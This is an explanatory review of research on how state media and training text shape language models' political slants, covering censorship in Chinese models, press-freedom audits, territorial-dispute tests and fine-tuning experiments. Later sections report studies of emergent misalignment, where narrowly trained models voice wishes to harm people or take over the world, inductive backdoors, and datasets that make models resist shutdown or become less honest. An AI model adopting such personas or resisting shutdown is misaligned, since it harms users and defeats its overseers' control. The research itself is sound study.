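The most direct evidence would come from base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the later stages. Several Chinese developers publish them alongside the finished versions. A researcher could give both versions the opening of a sentence about Taiwan and count how often each completes it with Beijing's wording. If the base model used that wording as often as the finished one, pretraining would be enough to explain it. If the base model's completions varied and the finished model's did not, post-training would be the more likely cause. The comparison separates the effects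 of the two stages less well than it used to, because developers now often include example instructions and other models' answers in pretraining.

Refusals suggest deliberate control, but that control may operate in the online service or in the model itself. A service can block a question before the model receives it. Qwen3 Max's service, for instance, returned an error message when Ko asked whether Taiwan is a country. Running a model on one's own computer removes such filters. A 2025 study found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when downloaded, so at least some of its censorship comes from training. By contrast, a downloadable Qwen model refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts in a test cited by Ko.

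The language in which a slant appears is also some evidence of its source. A slant found only in Chinese suggests Chinese training text, but political post-training done only in Chinese could produce the same pattern. A slant that is equally strong in English is harder to attribute to Chinese text, because English-language pages offer many competing accounts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were the most favourable to China in the repeat of Waight and colleagues' comparison, so they are better evidence of deliberate training than its Chinese answers. The case would be considerably stronger if the base model gave more varied answers in English than the finished version.

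## Crimea, disputed borders and state media beyond China

The evidence so far concerns one language and mostly one government. If a controlled press biases what models learn about China, models should also favour other governments in languages whose text comes mainly from countries with a controlled press. Waight and colleagues looked for this pattern in the last of their six studies, an audit of 37 countries that excludes China.

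### Press freedom and favourable answers

The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language. This included Vietnamese and Turkmen but ruled out Arabic and Spanish, because people in many countries write in them and no single government's media policy could explain what a model learns from the text. They also back-translated 108 questions to find languages that GPT-4o handled badly, and dropped those.

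Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet) answered 4,941 questions about the 37 countries, roughly 134 per country, with each question asked in both the national language and English. Most questions concerned political institutions, and the rest concerned leaders or the country as a whole. A language model then judged which answer in each pair reflected better on the country. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100.

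The judge preferred the answer in the national language more often in countries where the press was less free. In countries with the freest press, the national language made little difference or drew slightly less favourable answers. The researchers report that the result held when they repeated the audit with models current in 2026.

This is a correlation, and other differences between freer and less free countries could explain it. The six countries in the index's top band are Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, while the six in the bottom band are India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. The top group is richer, and AI companies may have put more post-training into its languages. Asking thousands of questions doesn't solve this problem, because the sample still has only 37 countries and neighbouring countries resemble each other.

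The models might write bland, positive text in languages they know poorly. In that case they should praise every country in those languages. To test this, the researchers also asked about the United States and China. Answers about those two countries generally did not vary with press freedom where the language is spoken, although the models described China somewhat more favorably in the languages of less free countries. Friendly coverage of China in those countries' media could explain this, but so could a general tendency to avoid criticizing governments.

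English text might also be unusually harsh about unfree governments, which would create a gap even if text in the other language didn't flatter them. The researchers therefore repeated 30% of the questions with Spanish, and then Chinese, in place of English. They thought Chinese might shrink the gap, since China's state media defend other authoritarian governments too. The pattern held in both cases, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese replaced English.

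The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, particularly for the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. Another reason may be that about half the leaders were opposition figures, whom state media have little reason to praise.

The index is a loose measure of state control because it also counts attacks on journalists and economic pressure on the press. More specific measures of censorship and propaganda, from the Varieties of Democracy research project, gave similar results. The correlation was weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet. Haiti's government, for instance, has little such capacity, but the country's press is not especially free. The choice of languages is also imperfect. South Africa is represented in the sample by Afrikaans, which only a minority of South Africans speak.

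Two other explanations are harder to rule out. People who write in Vietnamese or Uzbek may think better of their governments than foreigners do. Journalists in countries with a free press, such as Sweden, also criticise their own country more, which may explain part of the correlation. A better test would follow one country as its press became more or less free, since its language and neighbours would stay the same.

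### How much of the web comes from state media

The audit compares answers with press scores but does not examine the text that would have to connect them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. The articles come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two filtered collections of Common Crawl pages that developers use for pretraining.

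The researchers identified the outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that grades each outlet by how much the government controls it. They grouped its seven grades into "independent", which includes the BBC, and "controlled", which includes Xinhua and Russia's RT. The shares below are for FineWeb-2, which covers languages other than English.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state-media pages |
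|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Ukrainian | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

(Some outlets have no grade, so the remainder is not always independent.)

The highest shares tend to occur in languages with little text. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so about 30,000 articles make up 17.8% of the total. A model has few other sources for learning how people write about politics in Uyghur.

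A high share does not mean that the local government wrote the text. Nigeria has more Hausa speakers than any other country, but its state outlets contributed 323 pages in all languages other than English. Nearly all of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages must come from other countries' outlets, probably including the BBC's Hausa service. The Uyghur figure is also ambiguous because it may include Radio Free Asia, which published in Uyghur for many years. The Monitor has counted Radio Free Asia as controlled since it regraded American government broadcasters in 2025.

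Belarus shows the reverse problem. Its state outlets contributed 852,000 non-English pages, but the dataset has only about 160,000 state-media pages in Belarusian from all countries, so most of those 852,000 pages must be in another language, presumably Russian. Comparing a model's answers in Belarusian and English would miss the influence of the pages in that other language.

### A larger share of a smaller total

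In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025, mostly because independent state outlets nearly disappeared from the crawls. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, after a peak of 0.6% in early 2017. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent outlets fell from 0.22% to 0.01%.

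The change came in two steps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In 2024 independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 change to publishers blocking web crawlers, which a site can do by posting instructions telling them to stay away. A public broadcaster may not want AI companies to use its journalism without paying, while an outlet that exists to spread a government's views has less reason to object.

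Blocking a crawler does not remove pages it collected earlier. A developer who combines crawls from 2013 onwards still has years of BBC reports, so the loss should matter most for recent events, which appear only in the later crawls.

The 93% figure also depends on which year's grades are used. The researchers applied the 2025 grades to every year, so a Voice of America story from 2014 counts as controlled even though the Monitor regraded the broadcaster only in 2025. American government broadcasters account for about 9 million controlled English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

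### Why the figure for Chinese is so low

State outlets' own websites supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, but Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX to state-coordinated media. The figures differ mainly because WorldStateMedia counts a page only if it is on a state outlet's own website, whereas text matching also finds official wording republished elsewhere. Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, which is 0.2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

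That exact agreement is partly luck. The "known" sites in CulturaX include government offices and thousands of newspapers, many of them not on the Monitor's list. FineWeb-2 has 636 million Chinese pages, compared with 189 million in CulturaX, and the two collections cover different years and use different filters.

State media account for 0.2% of Chinese-language web pages, or about 1.3 million. Outlets in the People's Republic contributed at most 419,000 of these, their total for all languages other than English. By this count, they supply less than 0.07% of Chinese-language web pages. Many of the other state-media pages probably come from Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan. A developer who relied on a list of state websites would conclude that official Chinese wording was negligible.

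Domain counts can also overstate the amount of political wording, since they include unrelated articles such as Xinhua's football reports. They are the only figures available for most other languages. If newspapers in Belarus or Turkmenistan reprint official text as Chinese ones do, the shares in the table understate how much official text a model is trained on.

### Crimea in Russian and Ukrainian state media

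WorldStateMedia also shows opposing official wordings in training text. A Russian outlet reports in English that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one reports that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Li and colleagues found these sentences when comparing 246,984 articles from controlled Russian outlets with 22,017 from controlled Ukrainian ones, but they do not report how often each side uses either verb.

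A language model first turned each article into a list of facts that a reader could understand without the article. It was instructed to discard opinion and speculation, but "rejoined" and "annexed" remained because each is the main verb of a factual sentence. Filtering opinion out of a corpus would leave this kind of framing in place.

The Russian and Ukrainian texts both describe a clash in the Kerch Strait in November 2018. The Russian text says that Ukrainian boats had illegally crossed Russia's maritime border and that Russia detained more than 20 sailors. The Ukrainian text says that Russian ships fired on three Ukrainian vessels and captured 24 sailors. The numbers of sailors are compatible, but whether the border was Russia's depends on which country Crimea belongs to.

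To find what is distinctive about each side's text, the researchers used log-odds. The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by all the other words in the text. In its simplest form, the measure is

log-odds ratio = ln[(a + 1) ÷ (A − a + 1)] − ln[(b + 1) ÷ (B − b + 1)]

where a is the word's count among the A words of Ukrainian text, and b is its count among the B words of Russian text. Suppose "annexed" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words of Ukrainian text and 5 times in 10,000 words of Russian text. The ratio is 1.64, and the plus sign means that the word is typical of the Ukrainian side. With equal use it would be zero. Adding 1 to each count keeps the result finite when one side never uses the word.

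Log-odds also correct for the size of the corpora, which matters a great deal here. In English, the Russian outlets published 215,984 articles and the Ukrainian ones 4,066, a ratio of 53 to 1. A topic that both sides covered in proportion to their output would be 98% Russian. The table applies the calculation to topics instead of words, using the shares of facts that Li and colleagues report. (For English, it assumes that each side's facts are in proportion to its articles.)

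| Topic | Language of articles | Ukrainian share of facts | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerch Strait clash | English | 17.6% | 2.4 |
| Mejlis (Crimean Tatar assembly) | English | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| Kerch Strait clash | Russian and Ukrainian | 48.0% | −0.1 |
| Mejlis | Russian and Ukrainian | 68.1% | 0.8 |
| 2014 referendum | Russian and Ukrainian | 35.4% | −0.6 |
| Kerch Strait Bridge | Russian and Ukrainian | 4.0% | −3.2 |

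Ukrainian outlets supply less than a fifth of the English-language facts about the Kerch Strait clash, but they devote about 11 times as large a share of their coverage to it as Russian outlets do. This difference disappears in coverage for domestic readers. Coverage of the bridge Russia built to connect Crimea to its own territory comes almost entirely from Russian outlets.

A model could therefore pick up a slant from the choice of topic as well as from the verbs. It would learn a lot about the bridge's construction from a Russian-language corpus, and a lot about the persecution of Crimean Tatars from a Ukrainian-language one. Both corpora can be accurate and still leave a reader with different ideas of what matters in Crimea.

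The comparison is limited evidence about vocabulary. The model that extracted facts from the Russian and Ukrainian articles wrote them in English, so the wording is partly a product of its translation. State outlets are also a small part of a model's English training data, and private English-language newspapers commonly use "annexed" too. Russia's 53-to-1 advantage in articles therefore does not mean that a model will use "rejoined" rather than "annexed".

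The researchers also tested which features reveal an article's origin. For each English article on Crimea, software selected whichever of 19 yes-or-no questions was expected to most reduce uncertainty about the origin. For 93.9% of articles, that question was whether the text described Crimea as part of Russia. A language model can use the same clue in pretraining to predict whether "rejoined" or "annexed" comes next.

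### The BorderLines test

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories, including Crimea. It tests whether a model's answers change with the claimants' languages. For each question, the model says which claimant a territory belongs to, answering in each claimant's language and in English. The first version had 726 questions in 49 languages, and later versions have 720.

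The researchers used Google Translate to translate the sentence "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?" once into each language, then filled in names that had been translated separately. This keeps the wording the same for every territory, so the translation of "territory" can't vary with the countries involved.

The test scores answers by concurrence, which is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. Take Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims. Suppose a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. There are three scores:

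- Factual recall compares the English answer with the country that Wikipedia lists as controlling the territory. Here it is 100.
- Consistency is the average over all pairs of languages. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so it is 33.
- Geopolitical bias compares how often the model names the controlling country in that country's own language with how often it does so in the other claimants' languages.

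The formula for the third score is

bias = (agreement in controller's language − agreement in other claimants' languages) ÷ agreement in other claimants' languages

In 2023, GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. Dividing the 13.7-point difference by the second rate gives a bias of about 22%. This measure makes sense only as an average over many territories, since for Ceuta alone the second rate is zero.

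When asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 answered "Russia" and added that other countries recognise it as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and added that the annexation was illegal. The model evidently had information about both positions in both languages, and the language affected which one it put first. Its answer did not change for the Golan Heights (Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic) or Taiwan (the Republic of China in both Simplified and Traditional characters).

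A short instruction could affect the bias score as much as the language did. When GPT-4 had to begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper", the score fell to about 10%, and when it had to begin with "As a citizen of" the claimant country, the score rose to 34%. This suggests that some of the difference between languages comes from the model fitting its answers to the likely reader, rather than from having learned different facts in each language. The model tested is now more than three years old.

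"Factual recall" is a questionable name when the facts are in dispute. The model is asked whose territory a place is but gets credit for naming whoever controls it. Most governments regard the Golan Heights as Syrian territory under Israeli occupation, yet a model that answered "Syria" would lose marks wherever the reference list follows control on the ground. The consistency score avoids this problem because it compares the model's answers only with one another.

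### Reading state media at answer time

All these BorderLines answers came from what the model had learned in training. Many chatbots now search for pages and read them before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested this method on BorderLines with Wikipedia passages. Passages in several languages made the answers most consistent, while passages in only one language increased the bias.

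For the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with WorldStateMedia. They varied two things:

1. The pages were either in English, which the researchers treat as aimed at foreigners, or in other languages, aimed mostly at people at home.
2. The system searched either the state media of the country whose language the question was in, or the pooled state media of every claimant.

With the first search option, a question asked in Russian about Crimea would bring up only Russian outlets. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B.

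State media pages from one country moved the models' answers towards that country's claims, most of all when the pages were in English. With English pages, the bias score for Llama and Command-R exceeded 100%, meaning that these models named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in the other claimants' languages. The researchers can't tell whether the English pages were more slanted or the models were more influenced by English text.

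Differences in the number of English pages per country may also have affected the English result. The dataset has more than 8 million English pages for Russia, but 952 for Morocco and 124 for Argentina. A search of Argentina's pages would probably find little relevant to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims.

Searching all the claimants' media together made every model more consistent and less biased than searching one country's media, but it also produced the lowest factual recall. The researchers suggest that competing arguments drew the models away from Wikipedia's answer. Wikipedia passages raised recall in seven of eight settings, whereas state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. That comparison favours Wikipedia because the answers counted as correct also came from there.

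A model's answers also depend on how it uses the passages it retrieves. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had models weigh the arguments in those passages against each other before answering. On BorderLines questions, this raised GPT-4o's two agreement scores by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary retrieval.

These experiments did not change the models' weights, so they show how models respond to state media they are given, not what they learn from it in training. The experiments also supplied only one-sided sources. An ordinary search in Russian would return exiled newspapers and Wikipedia along with state agencies, and its effect on the answers would depend on the mix.

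Researchers can separate the influence of a chatbot's training from that of its web search by asking the same question with search off and on. A bias that appears without search comes from training, and the developer would have to retrain the model to remove it. If the bias appears only with search, changing which sites the chatbot reads may be enough. Publishers can make both problems worse by blocking crawlers. If a public broadcaster blocks search crawlers as well as those that collect training text, a chatbot answering a question about Crimea may find the Russian state agency's report but not the broadcaster's.

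## How learned wording spreads to wider attitudes

The scripted-news experiment showed that official wording can change a model's answers about the government behind that wording. The influence would be much wider if the wording also changed answers on subjects the text never mentions. Researchers have looked for this by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples) and then asking them about subjects the examples don't cover.

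### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 200 outdated bird names. The resulting model often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention and gave the number of American states as 38, correct only between 1876 and 1889. The telegraph was new several decades earlier, so the answers fit a vague idea of the past better than any particular year. A control model trained on modern bird names also gave some old-fashioned answers, so the old names can't account for all of them. Training on another of the paper's datasets, about Israeli dishes, produced a pro-Israel slant.

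*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains results such as a list of bird names changing what a model says about telegraphs. It attributes them to the kind of writer that the examples imply. In pretraining, a model has to learn how many different kinds of people write in order to predict text well. Post-training then develops one character, or persona, that answers users. Each further example shifts this persona towards the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. Someone who uses an outdated bird name probably lived long ago, and would also have had different ideas about recent inventions.

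This resembles Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the text from an old writer ÷ probability of the text from a modern writer)

Suppose the odds that a writer is from the nineteenth century start at 1 to 10,000, and an old writer is three times as likely as a modern one to use each bird name. If the names are independent clues, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes them roughly 6 to 1 in favour of the old writer. Many such weak clues can add up to near certainty. Training only makes the bird names more probable and doesn't calculate these odds, but one way to make the names more probable is to make all the model's answers more like an old writer's.

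Political vocabulary is at least as informative about a writer as bird names are. Someone who calls Taiwan's president the "leader of the Taiwan region" in print is almost certainly following Beijing's naming rules, and their other published views are fairly predictable. If the explanation is right, a model could learn those views from the name alone.

Some of the best evidence for the explanation comes from models that researchers trained to write code with security flaws. These models went on to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. But when the user in each training example explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the models broadly harmful. Writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice. By the same reasoning, developers might weaken the influence of official news by labelling its source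 in the training text, though this would need testing.

Examples in a prompt sometimes have a similar effect without any training. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, found that such examples could make several models take on the persona of a historical figure. Prompting did not work with the bird names or the Israeli dishes, so the effect seems to require training for those datasets.

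### The same facts in different words

Political wording usually comes with political content, so it is hard to tell which one changes a model. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came close to separating the two in an experiment on food safety. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on scientifically accurate answers to 100 questions. For a second model, they kept the content of the answers but rewrote them in the style of a wellness magazine, calling food "pure" or "compromised" instead of safe or unsafe.

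A language model then rated how credulous each model's answers were, from 0 to 1. On health questions, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.10. Training on the plain answers lowered the score by 0.05, and training on the wellness versions raised it by 0.48. Some of that rise may only reflect the judge's reaction to the tone, because the score also rose by 0.27 on control questions unrelated to science. Graham and colleagues got stronger evidence from a test with more at stake, in which they gave the models messages from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly each model disagreed. The original scored 0.74, and the model trained on the wellness versions scored 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G phone mast for intrusive thoughts, the original firmly corrected the mistake, while the wellness model responded with sympathy and called it understandable to want "decisive action".

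This is the closest published test of whether wording can change attitudes when the facts stay the same. However, it concerns pseudoscience, and the wellness versions changed the framing as well as individual words.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues' main experiment was about politics. They wrote 200 questions on economics, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers used dry academic prose and left out political parties and politicians. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on each set, the researchers asked about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and holiday planning. A judge scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated

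shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

The average shift was −0.186 after right-leaning training and +0.168 after left-leaning training. Answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Judges from three other model families gave nearly the same results, so the shift isn't specific to one judge.

The effect appears smaller in other measurements. On a separate set of opinion-survey questions, the partisan score moved from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. With Google's smaller Gemma 3 model, the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09, respectively.

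The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues infer that these answers still had right-leaning implications compared with the original model. GPT-4.1 may have started to the left of the balanced answers, in which case even perfectly balanced text would move it to the right. A developer who measures bias only as a change from the original model could mistake such a correction for a new slant.

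Style mattered here too. The shifts became weaker when the researchers rephrased the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone and kept the content the same. One possible reason is that academic prose suggests a particular kind of economist wrote the answers, and the chatbot tone removes that cue.

Training GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning economics also changed which physical directions it chose, apparently because English uses the same words for directions and political sides. The researchers asked 160 questions about directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose the options coded as right, which also included clockwise and starboard, 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose them about 54% of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics about 41%. Economic views give no reason to prefer a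 physical direction, so the model had evidently learned a link between the two meanings. Political associations can therefore spread through coincidences of vocabulary that differ between languages.

The researchers also tested for extreme views with two sets of leading questions and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
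| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

If the training had simply made one model right-wing, that model should have become more extreme on the hard-right questions only. Its score rose about as much on the hard-left ones. Part of the change therefore looks like a greater readiness to go along with leading questions of either kind. (In a summary for a 2026 workshop, Graham and colleagues write that benign prompts produce extreme answers 28% of the time. If that figure comes from the score of 0.28 in the table, it describes average severity and not frequency.)

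According to the workshop summary, the mechanism is unknown, and the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. For example, after Graham and colleagues trained a model on a music professor's snobbish praise of classical music, its answers moved to the right on transgender people and to the left on the environment. A professor might well hold both views, but "more right-wing" describes the change poorly.

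### A persona or a matter of distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that narrow training switches a model to a new persona. They fine-tuned several models on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and then asked 822 unrelated questions. Before the training, they had recorded each model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. From these they calculated how far each question lay from the average training example:

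distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Questions closer to the training examples got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format, by rewriting medical advice as computer code or code as advice, reduced the rate of harmful answers by about half on average.

For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to behave in an evil way. The correlation with distance was then −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so distance seems to matter under an evil instruction too, but in opposite directions for different models. Li and colleagues relied on the average correlation, which was close to zero, when they suggested that a persona, unlike fine-tuning, affects all questions alike.

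The two explanations are compatible, because a question that resembles the training text may bring out the learned persona more strongly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, provides more direct evidence of personas. It identifies patterns inside a model that correspond to a "toxic persona" and shows that strengthening or weakening them changes how harmful the model's answers are.

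The distance explanation predicts that an attitude learned from news about Taiwan would appear first in answers about similar disputes and in answers that read like news. It would affect answers about family life or music weakly, if at all. The economics results fit this pattern, because the largest shifts were on ideological subjects.

Small details of the data can distort such experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a handful of good examples removed a model's learned misbehaviour almost at once. Most of the effect disappeared when the good and bad examples were equally long. A comparison of political texts would need articles from each side that match in length and format as well as subject.

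### Side effects that readers miss

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well developers could prevent such effects by reading the training data first. The researchers used software to search for datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search targeted eight behaviours, including writing as if in the nineteenth century, resisting shutdown, and siding with the Trisolarans, a fictional alien species.

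The search produced 6,575 datasets that made a small Qwen model show the intended behaviour more often. Of these, 72% also worked on all five other models tested, which suggests that the effect depends mostly on the data. For the nineteenth-century persona, the figure was 85%. The datasets whose effects were hardest to predict transferred less often.

Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to look at some of the datasets and choose each one's likely effect from a list. They chose a correct effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which was that high because most datasets had several effects. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, though much of its success came from one common answer, resisting shutdown.

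The researchers found these datasets by deliberately searching for ones with such effects, so we can't infer from their number how often ordinary text has them. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After releasing the model, Anthropic found that the dataset had made it less honest.

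A filter that looks for slogans would therefore miss some of the text that changes a model's attitudes. Developers could instead limit which parts of the model the training can change. A model processes text in a series of layers, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that fine-tuning only the last three could teach the intended behaviour without causing unsafe behaviour elsewhere. When all the layers were trained, adjusting the usual settings reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour only by reducing what the model learned. Restricting training to a few layers is an option only for fine-tuning, because pretraining has to change every layer.

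### The lean of English corpora

All these experiments used text designed or selected to have an effect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the ordinary English text used to train three families of open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models label each document in large random samples as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of pretraining documents and about 2.5% of post-training documents were labelled left- or right-leaning.

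To compare the text with the models, the researchers used eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. A corpus's stance on an issue was

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To assess the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They gave each statement to a model 2,160 times, in varied wordings, and measured how consistently it agreed or disagreed.

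| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Later pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference data (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 4.47 | 0.93 |

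Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the labelling missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. So English text is not a neutral standard for measuring the slant of Chinese text. Left-leaning documents covered minority rights and renewable energy more, while right-leaning ones covered taxation, Christianity and gun laws more.

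The average correlation is 0.88, which sounds very strong, but it rests on only eight issues. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

With n issues, the 95% interval is z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3). For r = 0.88 and n = 8, this gives 1.38 ± 0.88, which converts back to correlations between 0.46 and 0.98. Even this range assumes that the issues are independent. But someone who wants more welfare spending usually wants more environmental protection too, so eight issues provide less information than the formula assumes.

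The way the issues are worded also raises the correlation. Some of them name left-wing policies ("expanded social welfare") and others right-wing ones ("restrictive migration policy"). A corpus and a model that both lean left will support the first kind and oppose the second, which produces a high correlation whatever the details. Here is an invented example:

| Issue | Corpus | Model |
|---|---|---|
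| More welfare | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| More environmental protection | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Less migration | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Freer markets | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The correlation is 0.96. Rewording the last two issues as "more migration" and "more regulated markets" removes their minus signs and changes the correlation to −1, although the positions themselves stay the same. The second version shows that the model leans left most strongly on the issues where the corpus leans left least. A correlation like the one Ceron and colleagues report is therefore good evidence that text and model lean in the same general direction, but poor evidence that a model's view on each issue follows the amount of text on each side of it.

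The correlation also does not link a model specifically to its own training text, because the stances of the four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon's answers would probably match Dolma 3, which its developers did not use, almost as well as they match its own training text, RefinedWeb.

OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 already showed the left-leaning pattern before post-training. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because it gave so many unusable answers. Post-training strengthened some of OLMo 3's stances but didn't change their direction. This counts against the idea that companies create the pattern only in post-training. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results are associations and don't show that changing the training text would change the model. The economics experiment shows that changing the text can change a model, though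 it used much more concentrated text.

### Why an attitude may stay within one language

Attitudes that a model learns from Chinese text don't always spread to English, which is surprising if training can spread an attitude from economics to criminal justice. Waight and colleagues suggested that shared tokens explain why scripted Chinese news had more effect in some languages than in others.

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) tested how much a shared script matters to a model's consistency across languages. They gave models English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced "Paris" with its name in another language, and checked whether the predicted endings stayed the same. Across 52 languages, the endings usually changed more when the name was in a different script. They also compared two similar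 models with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary has more whole words and fewer short pieces shared by several languages, but the model with the larger one was slightly more consistent, so shared tokens help but are not essential.

Processing inside the model also differs between languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, examined it with a method called the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For each question, they compared the probabilities of the answers in the question's own language with those of the same answers in English:

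log ratio = log(probability in the question's language ÷ probability in English)

In the smaller models, the ratio was below zero in the middle layers, so these models represented the answers in a form closer to English. They returned to the language of the question in the last layers, using English as a pivot, or shared intermediate form. In larger models the ratio rose above zero, from about layer 22 in the largest Gemma, so more of the processing stayed in the language of the question.

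If questions in Chinese and English pass through the same internal form, or pivot, an attitude attached to that form will affect answers in both languages. An attitude attached to processing specific to Chinese will appear only in Chinese answers. This may be why the larger models in Lim and colleagues' tests were more accurate, but their consistency between languages improved little relative to their size.

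Lim and colleagues also averaged the difference between a model's activations for the same questions in English and in another language, then added it while the model was answering in the other language. The answers became more like the English ones, and the smaller models also became more accurate. Subtracting the difference made the answers diverge. This is evidence that language-specific processing causes some of the inconsistency between languages. For political questions, the same method might transfer the political lean of English text along with its facts.

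Other attempts to bring languages closer together have had mixed results. Ai and colleagues got the largest gains in consistency from training on sentences that mix languages and from explicitly matching words across languages, while ordinary translated examples helped little. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes fine-tuning that strengthened a model's weak internal activity by 67% in Chinese and 88% in Malayalam. The model's score on a Malayalam science test rose by only 1.44 points, so two languages can become much more alike inside a model with little effect on its answers.

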